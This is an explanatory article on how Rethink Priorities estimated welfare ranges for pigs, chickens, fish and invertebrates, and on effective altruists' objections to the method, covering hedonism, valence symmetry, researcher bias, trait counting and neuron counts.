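# Rethink Priorities' welfare-range estimates: the objections from effective altruists and the replies

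## How the welfare-range numbers are produced

The Moral Weight Project compares how good and how bad life can feel for animals of different species, relative to humans. Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charities and funders, started the project in May 2021 and published estimates for 11 farmed species, including pigs, chickens, salmon, shrimp and bees, in January 2023. The philosopher Bob Fischer led the work and wrote the report. Its main audience was effective altruists, who try to direct money and effort to wherever they do the most good, so they have to ask whether a given sum would do more good if spent on caged hens or on sick children.

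People who compare health charities measure health loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Averting one DALY is equivalent to gaining a year of healthy human life. There was no equivalent unit for animals. *Weighing Animal Welfare*, the 2024 book that Fischer edited from the project, points out that the standard tools of animal welfare science compare conditions within a species. They can't compare a hen's condition with a pig's or a person's. Fischer's team wanted a conversion rate so that a benefit to an animal could go into the same cost-effectiveness calculation as a benefit to a human.

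### What the numbers measure

A welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare an individual can have at one time. The project sets the human range at 1, so a species at 0.5 has a range half as wide. A moral weight, by contrast, is the factor that converts a benefit to an animal into an equivalent benefit to a human. A welfare range can serve as a moral weight only under some further assumptions, which Rethink Priorities itself calls controversial.

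The estimates assume hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of good and bad feelings. Many people reject hedonism, but it makes the problem tractable, because the welfare range then depends only on how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can get. The estimates also assume unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Without it, one could grant that a pig suffers as much as a person and still count the pig's suffering for less. Finally, they assume valence symmetry (valence is how good or bad an experience feels), which means that an individual's worst state is as far below neutral as its best state is above it. For humans, the "best" state means the average welfare of an average person in full health, which is presumably well short of the most intense pleasure a person can feel.

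The phrase "at one time" means that the range compares intensities at a moment, not over a lifetime. Readers commonly misread the 2023 median for chickens, 0.332, as meaning that one person is worth three chickens, but people live much longer than chickens. Comparing whole lives requires multiplying the range by the lifespan. In Fischer's example, an animal with a range of 0.5 and a lifespan of 10 years has one sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a human who lives 80 years. He adds that charities seldom need the lifetime figure, because they are usually choosing between relieving some animals' suffering for a time and improving or saving human lives, and the animal side of that choice requires only the momentary range.

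### From traits to judgements

Nobody can measure the intensity of a pig's pain directly, and the pig cannot describe it. So the team looked for proxies, observable traits that might be indirect evidence about the welfare range. It chose them by starting from theories of what pleasure and pain are for. On one theory, pleasure and pain represent how good or bad something is for the animal's survival and reproduction. On another they provide a common scale for comparing options, and on a third they make learning possible. The team listed a trait if it arguably bore on one of these functions. Examples are parental care, anxiety-like behaviour and reversal learning, which is the ability to drop a response that used to bring a reward and switch to another. Critics dispute how much one can infer about intensity from such traits.

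Rethink Priorities then reviewed the published literature on more than 90 traits in each of the 11 species. The team consisted of three philosophers, two comparative psychologists, two fish welfare researchers, two entomologists, an animal welfare scientist and a veterinarian. For each pairing of species and trait, they chose one of five judgements: "likely no" (a probability of up to 25% that the species has the trait), "lean no" (25 to 50%), "unknown" (50%), "lean yes" (50 to 75%) or "likely yes" (above 75%). They aimed to spend an hour on each pairing and often spent two or three. Where they found no study of the species, they looked for studies of its family and then its order.

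The reviewers at first gave honey bees a "lean yes" for transitive inference (working out that A beats C from the facts that A beats B and B beats C) but gave pigs a "lean no". They had held the two animals to different standards, and they moved pigs up to "lean yes". Fresh reviewers also rechecked 15% of the traits for each species. They changed a few "unknowns" to "lean yes" but did not reverse any positive or negative judgements.

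The finished table has many unknowns and very few negatives. Information gets scarcer from land vertebrates to invertebrates, and it is especially scarce for emotional traits. This is partly because positive results are easier to publish, so researchers tend to test for abilities they already expect to find.

### From judgements to a range

In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the technical document behind the report, Laura Duffy explains how she turned the judgements into numbers. She used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to show how widely the results vary. If pigs scored "likely yes" on a trait, for example, each run draws a probability at random between 0.75 and 1, then uses that probability to decide at random whether pigs have the trait in that run. The simulation does this for every trait and every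 species, 10,000 times.

In the literature review, "unknown" meant a probability of 0.5 that a species has a trait, but Duffy set it to zero in the simulations. A "likely no" gets a probability between 0 and 0.25, or about 0.125 on average. A species that probably lacks a trait therefore scores slightly higher on it than a species nobody has studied. Duffy expects the zeros to make the estimates for several species too low.

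Traits that the team felt confident about count five times as much as the others. The program assumes that humans have every trait on the list, adds up each animal's points, and divides by the human total. Suppose the list has six traits, with one high-confidence trait worth 5 points and the others worth 1 each, so the human total is 10. If an animal has the high-confidence trait and two of the others in some run, its total is 7 and its welfare range in that run is 0.7. Some of the models cube the totals before dividing, which would give 343/1000, or about 0.34, for the same traits.

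The next step adjusts for the speed of experience. Flicker-fusion frequency is the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. Some animals still see flicker where humans see a steady light, and they may have more experience per second. In earlier work for Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft estimated about a 70% chance that species differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, and about a 40% chance that flicker fusion roughly tracks that rate. Duffy uses the product, 28%, as the probability that flicker fusion matters for the welfare range. If the adjustment is an ordinary expected value, a species with twice the human frequency would have its range multiplied by 1.28 (0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 2).

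The estimates so far assume that the animal is sentient, meaning that it can feel anything at all. The last step is to multiply them by the probability that it is. Duffy began with probabilities that three Rethink Priorities researchers had given in 2019. She then adjusted each one according to how many sentience-related traits the animal shows, compared with how many of them can operate unconsciously in humans. She dampened the adjustment with an exponent of one quarter, a choice she calls "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting median probabilities are 0.97 for pigs, 0.90 for chickens, 0.42 for bees and 0.33 for salmon. The 2019 work had not covered salmon or carp, so she started both from the probability for crabs.

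### Combining the models

Duffy ran this procedure for eight models, which differ in the traits they include and in how they use the totals. The *Moral Weight Explainer*, a draft guide for general readers, lists them. Three simply count traits, one using all of them, one leaving out the social ones, and one using only the high-confidence ones. Two cube the total, which widens the gaps between species. One focuses on pleasure and pain. The "higher/lower pleasures" model compares cognitive traits with hedonic ones, drawing on John Stuart Mill's view that some pleasures are of a higher kind. The "undiluted experience" model reverses that relation, so an animal with a lot of feeling and little cognition can score higher than a human.

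The team left out other models it had built. The equality model gives every sentient species the same welfare range as humans, and Fischer thought that using it could invite the accusation of biasing the estimates in favour of animals. Another model relied on quantitative measurements, and too much of that data was missing. Two more needed assumptions beyond the project's own.

Duffy combined the eight models by giving each an equal chance of being correct and drawing 10,000 values from the mixture. Critics dispute the equal weights. She also built a second mixture that adds a ninth model, which sets an animal's welfare range equal to its neuron count divided by a human's. The first three columns of figures below are the estimates that Rethink Priorities published in January 2023, and the last gives Duffy's medians without the neuron-count model. All are sentience-adjusted, meaning that the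 calculation multiplies the welfare range by the probability that the animal is sentient.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Median without neuron counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.565 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.368 |
| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 0.271 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.107 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 0.100 |
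| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.079 |
| Crayfish | 0 | 0.038 | 0.491 | 0.057 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.045 |
| Crabs | 0 | 0.023 | 0.414 | 0.036 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.019 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.003 |

The published figures include neuron counts. Duffy's nine-model mixture, which includes the neuron-count model, gives pigs 0.005, 0.512 and 1.031 at the three percentiles, almost exactly the published row. Her eight-model mixture, which omits that model, gives 0.199, 0.565 and 1.069. The low end differs so much because a pig has only about 0.00535 times as many neurons as a human. The neuron-count model has a weight of one ninth, so it supplies about 11% of the draws. Nearly all of the other draws for pigs are higher, so the 5th percentile falls at the neuron-count figure. Adding the model lowers the 5th percentile for pigs by a factor of about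 40 and the median by less than a tenth.

Bees have a higher estimate than salmon, which Fischer also finds implausible. He kept the result because the two ranges overlap heavily, because he worries about bias in favour of vertebrates, and because he saw no non-arbitrary way to correct it. Much of the gap seems to come from the sentience step. The median estimate for bees is 1.27 times that for salmon, and their median probability of sentience is 1.29 times as high. The starting point for the salmon probability had to be taken from crabs.

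The multiplication also affects how to read the table's low rows. The 0.071 for bees is closer to an expected value than to a median, because it is a range bees would have if sentient, multiplied by the chance that they are. If that chance is 42%, bees more likely than not feel nothing, and the median of their actual welfare range would be zero.

Fischer calls the figures placeholders and states his own views less precisely. Assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, he thinks there is a 65% chance that the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates in the study are within a factor of ten of one another. He puts the chance that none of those farmed vertebrates has more than double the range of another at 70%, although in the table the range for pigs is about nine times that for salmon. He suspects that the fish score low largely because researchers have studied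 them less.

### From a range to DALYs

Comparing charities also requires an estimate of how far a reform moves an animal within its welfare range. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with a campaign to get hens out of cages. Suppose that chickens have 10% of the human range. If the human range is 100 units and symmetrical, it runs from −50 to 50, and the chicken range runs from −5 to 5. Suppose also that over a year the average caged hen is at −2.5, halfway down the negative half of her range, and the average cage-free hen is at −1.25, a quarter of the way down. The reform then improves a hen's welfare by 1.25 units. One DALY is a year of the positive half of the human range, which is 50 units, so the reform averts 1.25/50 = 0.025 DALYs per chicken per year, or one DALY for every forty hens out of cages for a year.

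The 10% is a round number chosen for the example. The published median of 0.332 gives 0.083 DALYs, and the 5th and 95th percentiles give 0.0005 and 0.217.

Valence symmetry makes no difference to the welfare range, but it does matter here. Chickens whose welfare ran from −9 to 1 would still have a range of 10. A quarter of the negative part would now be 2.25 units, though, and with humans still at −50 to 50 the same reform would avert 0.045 DALYs. (Fischer's report gives 0.225 for a variant in which humans run from 0 to 100. On those numbers the answer should be 0.0225.)

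### The 2024 revision

When Fischer announced *Weighing Animal Welfare* for Rethink Priorities, he wrote that the "basic methodology remains unchanged". The contributors had tried to explain it more clearly, motivate it better and bring out its limits. Fischer's chapter on the estimates still goes from proxies to a literature review and then to aggregation, but the estimates changed.

The means for pigs and chickens changed modestly between Duffy's nine-model mixture and the book, from 0.484 to 0.44 for pigs and from 0.326 to 0.40 for chickens. Carp rose from 0.175 to 0.24 and black soldier flies from 0.044 to 0.073. These increases look much larger if the book's means are compared with the medians published in 2023. For black soldier flies, the increase is then more than fivefold, because the 2023 distributions have long upper tails that raise the mean well above the median. The book gives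 shrimp a 40% probability of sentience, according to the forum post *Discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point*. In 2023 Duffy had no sentience estimate for shrimp and used the starting distribution for crabs, which has a median of 31% and a mean of 43%.

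## Hedonism, valence symmetry and the dispute over starting beliefs

The estimates count only feelings, and readers objected to that from the start. Joel Tan, who compares charitable causes at the research group CEARCH, commented under the Rethink Priorities figures in January 2023 that he also cares about life, freedom, achievement and love. If these things add a lot to a person's welfare and most animals can't have them, a healthy year for a human is worth much more, relative to an animal's year, than the table implies.

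Most philosophers would agree with Tan that feelings aren't everything. A commenter on Jeff Kaufman's *Weighing Animal Worth* (2023) cited a 2020 survey of philosophers in which hedonism was clearly a minority view. The most popular were objective list theories, which hold that several things are good for you whether or not you enjoy them. These lists typically include knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure.

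### How much other goods could add

Before releasing the figures, Rethink Priorities tried to work out how much assuming hedonism could matter. Fischer argued from the case of Tortured Tim, an imaginary man who is in extreme physical pain but still has friends, love, knowledge and practical skills. Fischer thinks it obvious that Tim is badly off overall. If he weren't, it would make sense for him to choose an extra day of torture over dying a day sooner.

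If human feelings run from −50 to 50, the hedonic range is 100. Tim is at −50, and the goods in his life other than feelings don't lift him above zero, so they are worth less than 50. Adding them gives a total range below 150, or 1.5 times the hedonic range. But torture may have cost Tim some of these goods, such as autonomy. If he has kept only half of them, the full set is worth less than 100 and the total range is below 200. Some bads aren't feelings either, such as the violation that torture involves. If these bads mirror the goods, they extend the range downward by less than 100, which keeps the total below 300.

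If an animal has none of these extra goods and bads, its range stays the same while the human range triples, so its relative figure falls by two thirds. A chicken's figure of 0.1 would fall to about 0.03, and the published median of 0.332 would fall to 0.11. Fischer then allows for a factor of ten, "just to be cautious".

The bound comes from the verdict on Tim, not from the premise that feelings matter on almost every theory of welfare. Feelings could matter on every theory and still account for only a hundredth of the human range. Some people reject the verdict on Tim. A commenter called Larks thought Fischer had set extraordinary pain against rather ordinary goods. In Larks's version, Tim has frostbite on a trek to the North Pole with his oldest friends, talks every day to the sweetheart he plans to marry, and is keeping a promise to his grandfather. Larks judged this Tim well above zero.

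Fischer lost that intuition once he pictured the uncontrollable shivering and the muscle spasms. He also asked how positive Tim's welfare could be. For the range to grow tenfold, the full set of goods has to be worth 450 units. If Tim had half of them, his welfare would be 175 while he was being tortured, more than three times what the greatest pleasure alone could give anyone. Few people will accept this, but Fischer reports that committed objective list theorists "just bite the bullet" and insist that Tim's life is well worth living. He suspects them of confusing a meaningful life with one that is good for the person living it.

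A case about pleasure is harder for Fischer to answer. A commenter called Leonard imagined Sarah, who can either enter a machine that gives her perfect bliss or stay outside with a modestly good life and a limited share of the other goods. Many people think she should stay outside. Fischer replied that a threefold range can accommodate this. If the machine's bliss is worth 50 and the other goods are worth up to 100, a life outside with half of those goods and 12.5 units of pleasure is worth 62.5, which is more than the machine gives her.

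Leonard correctly replied that the result depends on how large a share of the goods Sarah has. If her pleasure outside is 5 and she has a tenth of the possible goods, staying out is better only if that tenth is worth more than 45. The full set would then be worth more than 450, and the range would be more than ten times as large. If her share is smaller, the range must be even larger.

Tim's case caps the goods at 100, but this version of Sarah's puts them above 450, so either one of the intuitions is wrong or welfare isn't the simple sum Fischer takes it to be. Leonard thought his objection might not matter much in practice, because most decisions about farmed animals concern suffering, and intuitions about suffering favour Fischer. The argument sets a reasonable limit of a factor of three for people who agree about Tim, but no limit for people who don't.

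Nick Laing, who runs an organisation that helps people, used Fischer's numbers in *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* (2024) to put the effect of assuming hedonism at 1.5 to 10 times. Laing disputed Fischer's conclusion that even a factor of ten left it far from clear that the choice of theory would be "practically relevant", arguing that a modeller shouldn't dismiss a factor as too small while other choices are still to come. That seems right, because several modest factors can multiply into a large one. Fischer answered that people who regard feelings as one part of welfare should use the welfare-range estimates as a baseline and adjust them.

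He had told Tan that even a very large adjustment might not change what donors should do. If the other goods made the human range 100 times as large relative to every animal's, corporate campaigns, which press companies to treat their animals better, would still look very good in many calculations. Rethink Priorities cites an old estimate by Open Philanthropy, a large funder, that such campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the top global health charities if a year of chicken life counts the same as a year of human life. Multiplying by the project's welfare range for chickens, 0.332, and dividing by 100 leaves a factor of 33. Vasco Grilo, commenting under Laing's post, estimated a multiple of about 1,500 using the project's welfare ranges, which a hundredfold cut would reduce to 15. Fischer (2024) also quotes Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who thought farm animal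 welfare looks like an outstanding cause even if chickens are only 1 to 10% as important as humans.

This reply is a better defence of the campaigns than of the welfare-range figures, and it depends heavily on estimates of what campaigns achieve. In closer comparisons, a factor of three or ten can determine the result.

### Where zero falls

In the cage-free example, the benefit in DALYs is a quarter of the negative part of a hen's welfare range, divided by the positive part of a person's, so it depends on where zero falls in each range. In every row below, a chicken's range is 10% of a human's.

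| Human range | Chicken range | DALYs averted per hen per year |
|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | −5 to 5 | 0.025 |
| 0 to 100 | −9 to 1 | 0.0225 |
| −50 to 50 | −9 to 1 | 0.045 |
| −90 to 10 | −9 to 1 | 0.225 |

Rethink Priorities mistakenly printed 0.225 DALYs for the ranges in the second row. That figure is correct for the last row, where humans are as skewed towards suffering as chickens are.

Fischer has said that asymmetry makes at most a twofold difference. That is true while the human range stays symmetrical, because the negative part of a chicken's range can at most grow from half of the range to all of it. It isn't true in the last row, where the human range is asymmetrical. That row is worth taking seriously because the "best" human state is just average healthy life, so symmetry implies that the worst agony is only as bad as such a life is good. Most people would surely say that it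 is much worse. If they are right, reforms for hens are worth more, relative to extra years of human life, than the project's example suggests, whereas the objection to hedonism lowers the animals' figures.

Asymmetry can also reverse a comparison between species. Lizka, who curated the estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagined replacing an animal at the bottom of its welfare range with an animal of another species at the bottom of a range half as wide. If the ranges run from −10 to 10 and from −5 to 5, the replacement is an improvement. If they run from −4 to 16 and from −9 to 1, it makes things worse. Fischer agreed that the neutral point is important and very hard to locate. Fischer has also said that the project discusses symmetry only in a supplementary report on asymmetries built into theories of welfare. That report doesn't focus on asymmetries that arise from an animal's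 physiology, which could well be the ones that matter for hens.

### Where the researchers started

Kaufman's own objection is that the research probably attracts people who already favor animals. He suspects that people rarely get deeply interested in the moral weight of animals unless they start with an unusually high view of it, because those who think humans matter far more are more likely to work on poverty or global catastrophes. Junior researchers, he argues, then absorb the views of the people around them. He predicts that a group with no special concern for animals would arrive at much lower figures if it studied the question in isolation.

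He doesn't think this matters much for choosing among animal charities, because the donors and the researchers have similar outlooks. It matters more for questions like whether humanity's growing welfare outweighs the growing suffering of livestock. Kyle Fish's *Net Global Welfare May Be Negative and Declining* tentatively concludes that the total is negative and getting worse. When Kaufman reran the analysis with lower weights for animals, the trend was roughly flat at a third of the original weights and upward at a tenth. Rethink Priorities allows that assuming hedonism could by itself change its estimates by factors of that size.

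Laing made the same complaint about the project's team. He couldn't find anyone on it who had publicly doubted that animals have high moral weight, and he noted that Fischer and Adam Shriver, another major contributor, had a body of work supporting animal welfare. He didn't estimate how much difference this made.

Peter Wildeford, co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities, offered himself as a counterexample. He used to think that a human year was worth between 100 and 1,000 chicken years, with a mean of about 300, assuming that chickens are sentient. After reading the project's reports, he lowered his estimate to about 3. He granted that the head of the organisation would be expected to end up agreeing with it, and said that he had done none of the research himself. Kaufman first guessed that even a ratio of 300 put Wildeford at about the 95th percentile of sympathy for animals, but became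 less sure after seeing informal surveys with median answers for chickens of roughly 500 and 1,000. It was unclear whether people in those surveys were comparing lives or years of life.

Fischer pointed to his own record, which includes a book criticising arguments for veganism. He had also admitted to Tan that, after 12 years of work on animal issues, he isn't above motivated reasoning. Tan had said much the same about the critics, including himself.

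A selection effect is a reason to trust the team's judgement calls less, and the project contains many, including the assumption of hedonism and the choice of traits. It also suggests the likely direction of any error. But it doesn't show how large the error is or which step contains it, and some of the team's choices, such as setting unknown traits to zero, lowered the estimates for animals. Fischer told Laing that what matters is whether the decisions were wrong, however friendly to animals they look.

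It is also not obvious what an unbiased starting point would be. A commenter on Laing's post observed that everyone in the debate is human and will naturally favour humans. Another commenter, replying to Kaufman, compared the case to foreign aid, arguing that most people value foreigners less than their compatriots but that this is no reason to adjust an aid analyst's conclusions towards public opinion.

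These replies don't refute Kaufman's more modest claim. He expects two people who start at the 5th and 95th percentiles to finish further apart than two who both start at the 95th. Wildeford's change of mind is good evidence that the reports can change people's views a lot, but it is not evidence of where a real sceptic would end up. To find that out, sceptics would have to do the work themselves. Laing's *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?* (2025) called for a new team that would include sceptics and exclude the original researchers. A commenter proposed that two teams with opposite leanings work without seeing each other's results, then reconcile them. Fischer welcomed diverse perspectives but said he would much prefer a consortium.

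### Where the readers started

Sempere (2023), in *A Bayesian Adjustment to Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates*, calculated how the figure for chickens should change his own prior, meaning his belief before seeing the research. In that prior, he assigned a 40% chance to not caring about chicken suffering at all, and the other 60% to values mostly between 1/5000 and 1/100 of the weight he gives to a human's contentment. He also assumed a 50% chance that the research had gone wrong, in which case it could have produced any figure. Otherwise, he assumed its figure would be within a factor of ten of the truth.

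On these assumptions, sound research could produce the figure of 0.332 only if the true value were at least 0.033, and Sempere's prior made such values extremely unlikely. He therefore ended up 99.5% confident that the research had gone wrong, meaning that it failed to describe his values. His average value for a chicken rose only from 0.00172 to 0.00196. The prior determined nearly all of this result, and he would have discounted any higher published figure in the same way. Sempere warned readers not to take the result literally, because he had treated welfare ranges as exchange rates between humans and chickens and had ignored the width of the published intervals.

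Fischer replied that people should "basically ignore" their priors about animals' welfare ranges, because those priors are probably uncalibrated, biased and not really about welfare ranges. The last point applies to Sempere's prior, which describes how much he cares about chickens, whereas the project estimates how intensely they can feel. Sempere pointed out that he had already said this, and added that others have little to object to if he is only describing what he values. Fischer observed that someone could dismiss evidence about other humans in the same way. Sempere accepted that as a drawback of his position.

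*Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, a post that Rethink Priorities published before the estimates, makes the fuller case against such intuitions. It argues that even a more extreme result, that chickens and humans have equal welfare ranges, wouldn't by itself discredit the method. The conclusion that so much money should go to chickens may seem unbelievable, but it also depends on a moral theory such as utilitarianism, under which people should maximise total welfare. Rejecting the result because of what we might then have to do for chickens is like denying that people die of preventable diseases because we might then have to help them.

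Others find it implausible that a chicken could suffer as intensely as a person. Nobody has been able to check this intuition the way forecasters can check theirs against events. People may be mistaking the greater variety of human feelings for greater intensity. Eating habits may also play a part. In a 2011 experiment, Bratanova and colleagues told people about a marsupial from Papua New Guinea, and those who heard that humans hunt it for food thought it less likely to be able to suffer.

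These are good reasons to distrust a gut feeling about chickens. They give less support to the estimates, because nobody can check those either. Rethink Priorities concedes that it has no independent way to tell whether its welfare ranges are accurate. Everyone also needs some starting assumptions, and the project assumes, for example, that humans have every trait on its list.

Some of the dispute, including Sempere's part in it, comes from reading the figures as estimates of how much animals matter. In his reply to Laing's 2025 post, Fischer wrote that "one important criticism of the MWP is that it's badly named". He explained that the project estimates differences in how intensely animals can feel, and that these can serve as moral weights only "given lots of contentious assumptions".

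## Counting traits and counting neurons

If the project measures how intensely animals can feel, the traits on its list have to be good evidence of intensity. James Brobin (2026) doubts that they are in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*. He mainly criticizes the simple additive model, which supplies most of the estimate in *Weighing Animal Welfare*. In that model, an animal's welfare range rises in proportion to how many of 48 listed traits, or proxies, it has. The 2023 figures used a longer list and more models, but most of those models also counted traits, so his objections apply to those figures too.

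An invented example shows how much the scoring choices matter. Suppose a list has ten equally important proxies and humans have all of them. Reviewers rate an animal "likely yes" on four and "unknown" on the other six. A "likely yes" counts as 0.875 on average and an "unknown" as zero, so the animal scores 3.5 out of 10.

| Toy case | Score relative to humans |
|---|---|
| Four "likely yes", six unknown | 0.35 |
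| Three of the unknowns turn out to be "likely yes" | 0.61 |
| Each unknown counts as a 50% chance | 0.65 |
| Each known trait gets half credit, because humans have more of it | 0.175 |
| The list gains ten traits that only humans have | 0.175 |
| The original score is cubed | 0.04 |

### Scoring the traits

Most of the proxies come in degrees, but the project scores them as present or absent. Brobin points out that shrimp and bonobos both count as social, though bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. Laing similarly objected in 2024 that a pig that shows anxiety-like behaviour gets as much credit as a human, though he thinks human anxiety is likely to be more intense. He guessed that giving full credit had raised the animals' figures by 2 to 10 times.

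Rethink Priorities accepts that this is a limitation. Researchers could grade reversal learning by how quickly an animal learns to suppress its old response, and evidence that shrimp reach only the second of ten levels could change the estimate for shrimp a lot. Parental care is harder to grade. Human care obviously differs from a hen's, but Fischer sees no way to quantify the difference without introducing a bias towards humans. He told Laing that any discount needs a principled basis, which is fair, although giving full credit doesn't have much of a basis either. Both sides face the problem that having more of a trait needn't mean feeling more. For example, a bonobo's richer social life may not make its worst experiences more intense.

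Unstudied traits have the opposite effect, because the simulations score them as zero. According to Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table*, reviewers also chose "unknown" readily, because academics are reluctant to assert anything they can't justify to their peers. Laing doubted that correcting for the zeros would change the results more than twofold, and in the toy case, counting each unknown as a 50% chance multiplies the score by 1.9. But the score of an animal with two known traits and eight unknown ones would more than triple, from 0.175 to 0.575. Fish and insects are the most likely to gain from this correction.

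Rethink Priorities also concedes that the scarcity of negative findings probably makes its estimates too high, and considers a discount of 25 to 50% reasonable. It's not obvious that the scarcity raises the estimates, since a trait marked "unknown" already scores slightly less than one marked "likely no". A better reason for a discount is that some of the published positive findings may be wrong.

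Brobin also objects that the list could have been much longer. He expects that with 5,000 proxies instead of 48, cognitively sophisticated animals would pull further ahead, because they probably have many more narrow abilities. But length alone doesn't change a score. If the toy list doubled and the animal had the same share of the new traits, it would still score 0.35. The score depends on which traits are on the list, and the project chose them with humans as the standard. Fischer told Laing that the team could have counted abilities that humans lack, such as sensing magnetic fields, but didn't.

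The choice of formula matters more than any of this. Brobin argues that some proxies might multiply together, so that each additional one widens the range by more than the last. Two of the 2023 models cube their scores, which would cut the toy score from 0.35 to 0.04. If each additional proxy mattered less than the last, a square root might be appropriate, which would raise the toy score to 0.59. The literature review gives no reason to prefer one of these formulas over another, because it covers which traits animals have and not how traits combine to produce intensity.

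Fischer replied to Brobin that he agreed with all of these limitations, but said the uncertainties "cut in different directions". Filling in unknowns would raise the estimates for animals like fish and flies, while scoring traits by degree would lower some estimates. He called the net effect an open question and thought the corrected figures would almost certainly differ from the published ones. This is a decent answer to the charge of bias but a weaker one to the charge of unreliability, because errors in opposite directions cancel only if they are about the same size. In the toy case, filling in three unknowns less than doubles the score, while cubing the score divides it by eight.

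He also said that these are toy models that nobody should trust on their own. He thinks they make sense only alongside a general argument that, given hedonism, species probably don't differ much, and a policy of minimising unjustifiable differences between species. Readers who accept both have some reason to use the figures, but a count of traits offers little to those who presume, until shown otherwise, that a shrimp's feelings are far fainter than a person's.

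### Why bees rank above salmon

Bees outrank salmon mostly because they have a higher estimated probability of sentience. Dividing each published median by the median probability gives about 0.17 for both animals. Dividing medians is only approximate, but Duffy's means are also close, at 0.32 for bees and 0.30 for salmon. So if both animals are sentient, the method gives them roughly equal welfare ranges.

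Crabs were also a doubtful stand-in for salmon. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated animal consciousness for Open Philanthropy, put the probability of being conscious at 70% for rainbow trout, which are close relatives of salmon, and 20% for a species of crab. If salmon were also given a 70% probability of being conscious, their figure would be about 0.12, well above the figure for bees.

Many people will still find it odd that a sentient bee has as wide a range as a sentient salmon. Part of the explanation may be what researchers have chosen to study. There are fewer unknowns for bees than for the fish on cognitive traits, but more on emotional ones. The reviewers found a few suggestive studies of panic-like behaviour and hyperalgesia (heightened sensitivity to pain) in fish, but none in bees. Giving these traits most of the weight would favour the fish. Fischer has responded that focusing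 on such traits would also narrow the gaps between species, because the large number of cognitive proxies is one of the main reasons invertebrates score so far below humans.

### More kinds, more levels or stronger feelings

Even a perfect record of which traits each animal has might not be evidence of how intensely the animals can feel. Brobin gives the example of anxiety. If anxiety blocks out an animal's other emotions, being able to feel it adds a kind of bad experience without making the animal's worst experience any worse.

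Rethink Priorities considered whether different feelings add up. If they do, maximal pain together with maximal shame is worse than maximal pain alone, and an animal with more kinds of feeling has a wider range. If maximal pain instead takes up all of an animal's attention, the other feelings affect how well its life goes but not how wide its range is. Fischer's team was sceptical that feelings add up but gave the idea some credence, so it counted the variety of emotions as relevant. The published report also says that variety probably doesn't matter under hedonism, which is hard to reconcile with a method that adds points for each additional emotion.

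The cognitive traits raise a more serious difficulty. Rethink Priorities reasons that feelings help animals choose between options, so animals that face more complex choices should have a richer system of feelings. But complex choices require acuity, the number of levels of good and bad feeling an animal can tell apart, and don't obviously require more extreme levels. Someone who could feel slight discomfort and unbearable agony, but nothing in between, would have a wide range and very low acuity.

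An ant might have only two levels of bad feeling, with starvation at level 2 and both mild hunger and the fear of drowning at level 1. When slightly hungry, it may risk drowning to reach a leaf, which is a bad trade. Evolution could correct this in two ways. Granularization would move the fear of drowning to a new level 1.5 and leave starvation at level 2. Expansion would move the fear of drowning to level 2 and starvation to a new level 3. Only expansion makes the ant's worst feeling worse, but either change leads it to make the better choice, so evidence of good decision-making can't show which one occurred.

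*Weighing Animal Welfare* briefly concedes this point. In it, Shriver draws on an unpublished draft by the philosopher Henry Shevlin and finds no particular reason to assume that expansion happens.

The reasons to expect acuity and range to go together are not strong. One is that natural selection might keep a simple animal's pain mild because intense pain could distract it from its other needs, but an animal about to starve should neglect most of its other needs. Another is that intense pain might take more energy to produce, but nobody knows whether it does. Even a correlation would not be enough to justify the figures, because turning a count of traits into a welfare range also requires knowing how fast the range grows with acuity. The simple additive model just assumes that the range grows in proportion to the count.

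This objection doesn't favour humans, because if the traits are poor evidence of intensity, they are poor evidence both that a pig's pain is severe and that an insect's is mild. The estimates would then depend little on the literature review. Fischer's policy of minimising unjustified differences would move them closer to equality, while a prior like Sempere's would keep them close to zero.

### Larger experiences

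Two animals could also feel equally intense pain and still differ in how much pain there is. Laing cites the economist Philip Trammell, who argues that experiences have a size as well as an intensity. Someone with an ache in both arms is worse off than someone with an equally intense ache in one arm. Closing one eye seems to shrink the visual field, and Trammell thinks the whole field of experience could similarly be smaller in some animals than in others. A fly might feel as depressed as a person "from head to toe" but have a much smaller experience of depression.

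Trammell and Fischer disagree about what happens when surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of a person's brain. Both accept that the result is two streams of experience, each feeling one side of the body. Fischer thinks each stream can still suffer about 99% as much as the original person, since it can have nearly all the same kinds of experience. On his view, putting the body in an ice bath would be about 1.98 times as bad as before the operation. Trammell thinks each stream feels about half as much, so the total is about the same or slightly lower.

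Trammell's answer seems more natural here, because it would be strange if cutting a brain in two nearly doubled the suffering it can produce. He also argues that if dividing a large brain into smaller and smaller ones kept increasing the total capacity for welfare, it would be odd for that capacity to vanish once only separate neurons were left. He therefore suspects that moral weight increases more than proportionally with the number of neurons.

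That last step is much more speculative. Half a human brain receives signals from half a human body, but a fly's brain receives signals from a whole fly, and nobody knows how to compare the two fields of experience. Trammell allows that people's greater concern for larger animals could be a bias towards minds like their own. Still, the argument reveals a gap in the welfare ranges, because equal intensity implies equal capacity for welfare only if the experiences are the same size, and the project has no measure of size.

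### The case for neuron counts and against them

Laing would have given more weight to neuron counts. They are among the more objective things to compare across species, and they correlate fairly well with intelligence and with people's intuitions about which animals matter more. They also give much lower figures than the project's, with the figure for pigs about a hundredth of the project's median. Laing estimated that largely dismissing neuron counts had raised the animals' figures by a factor of 1.5 to 5.

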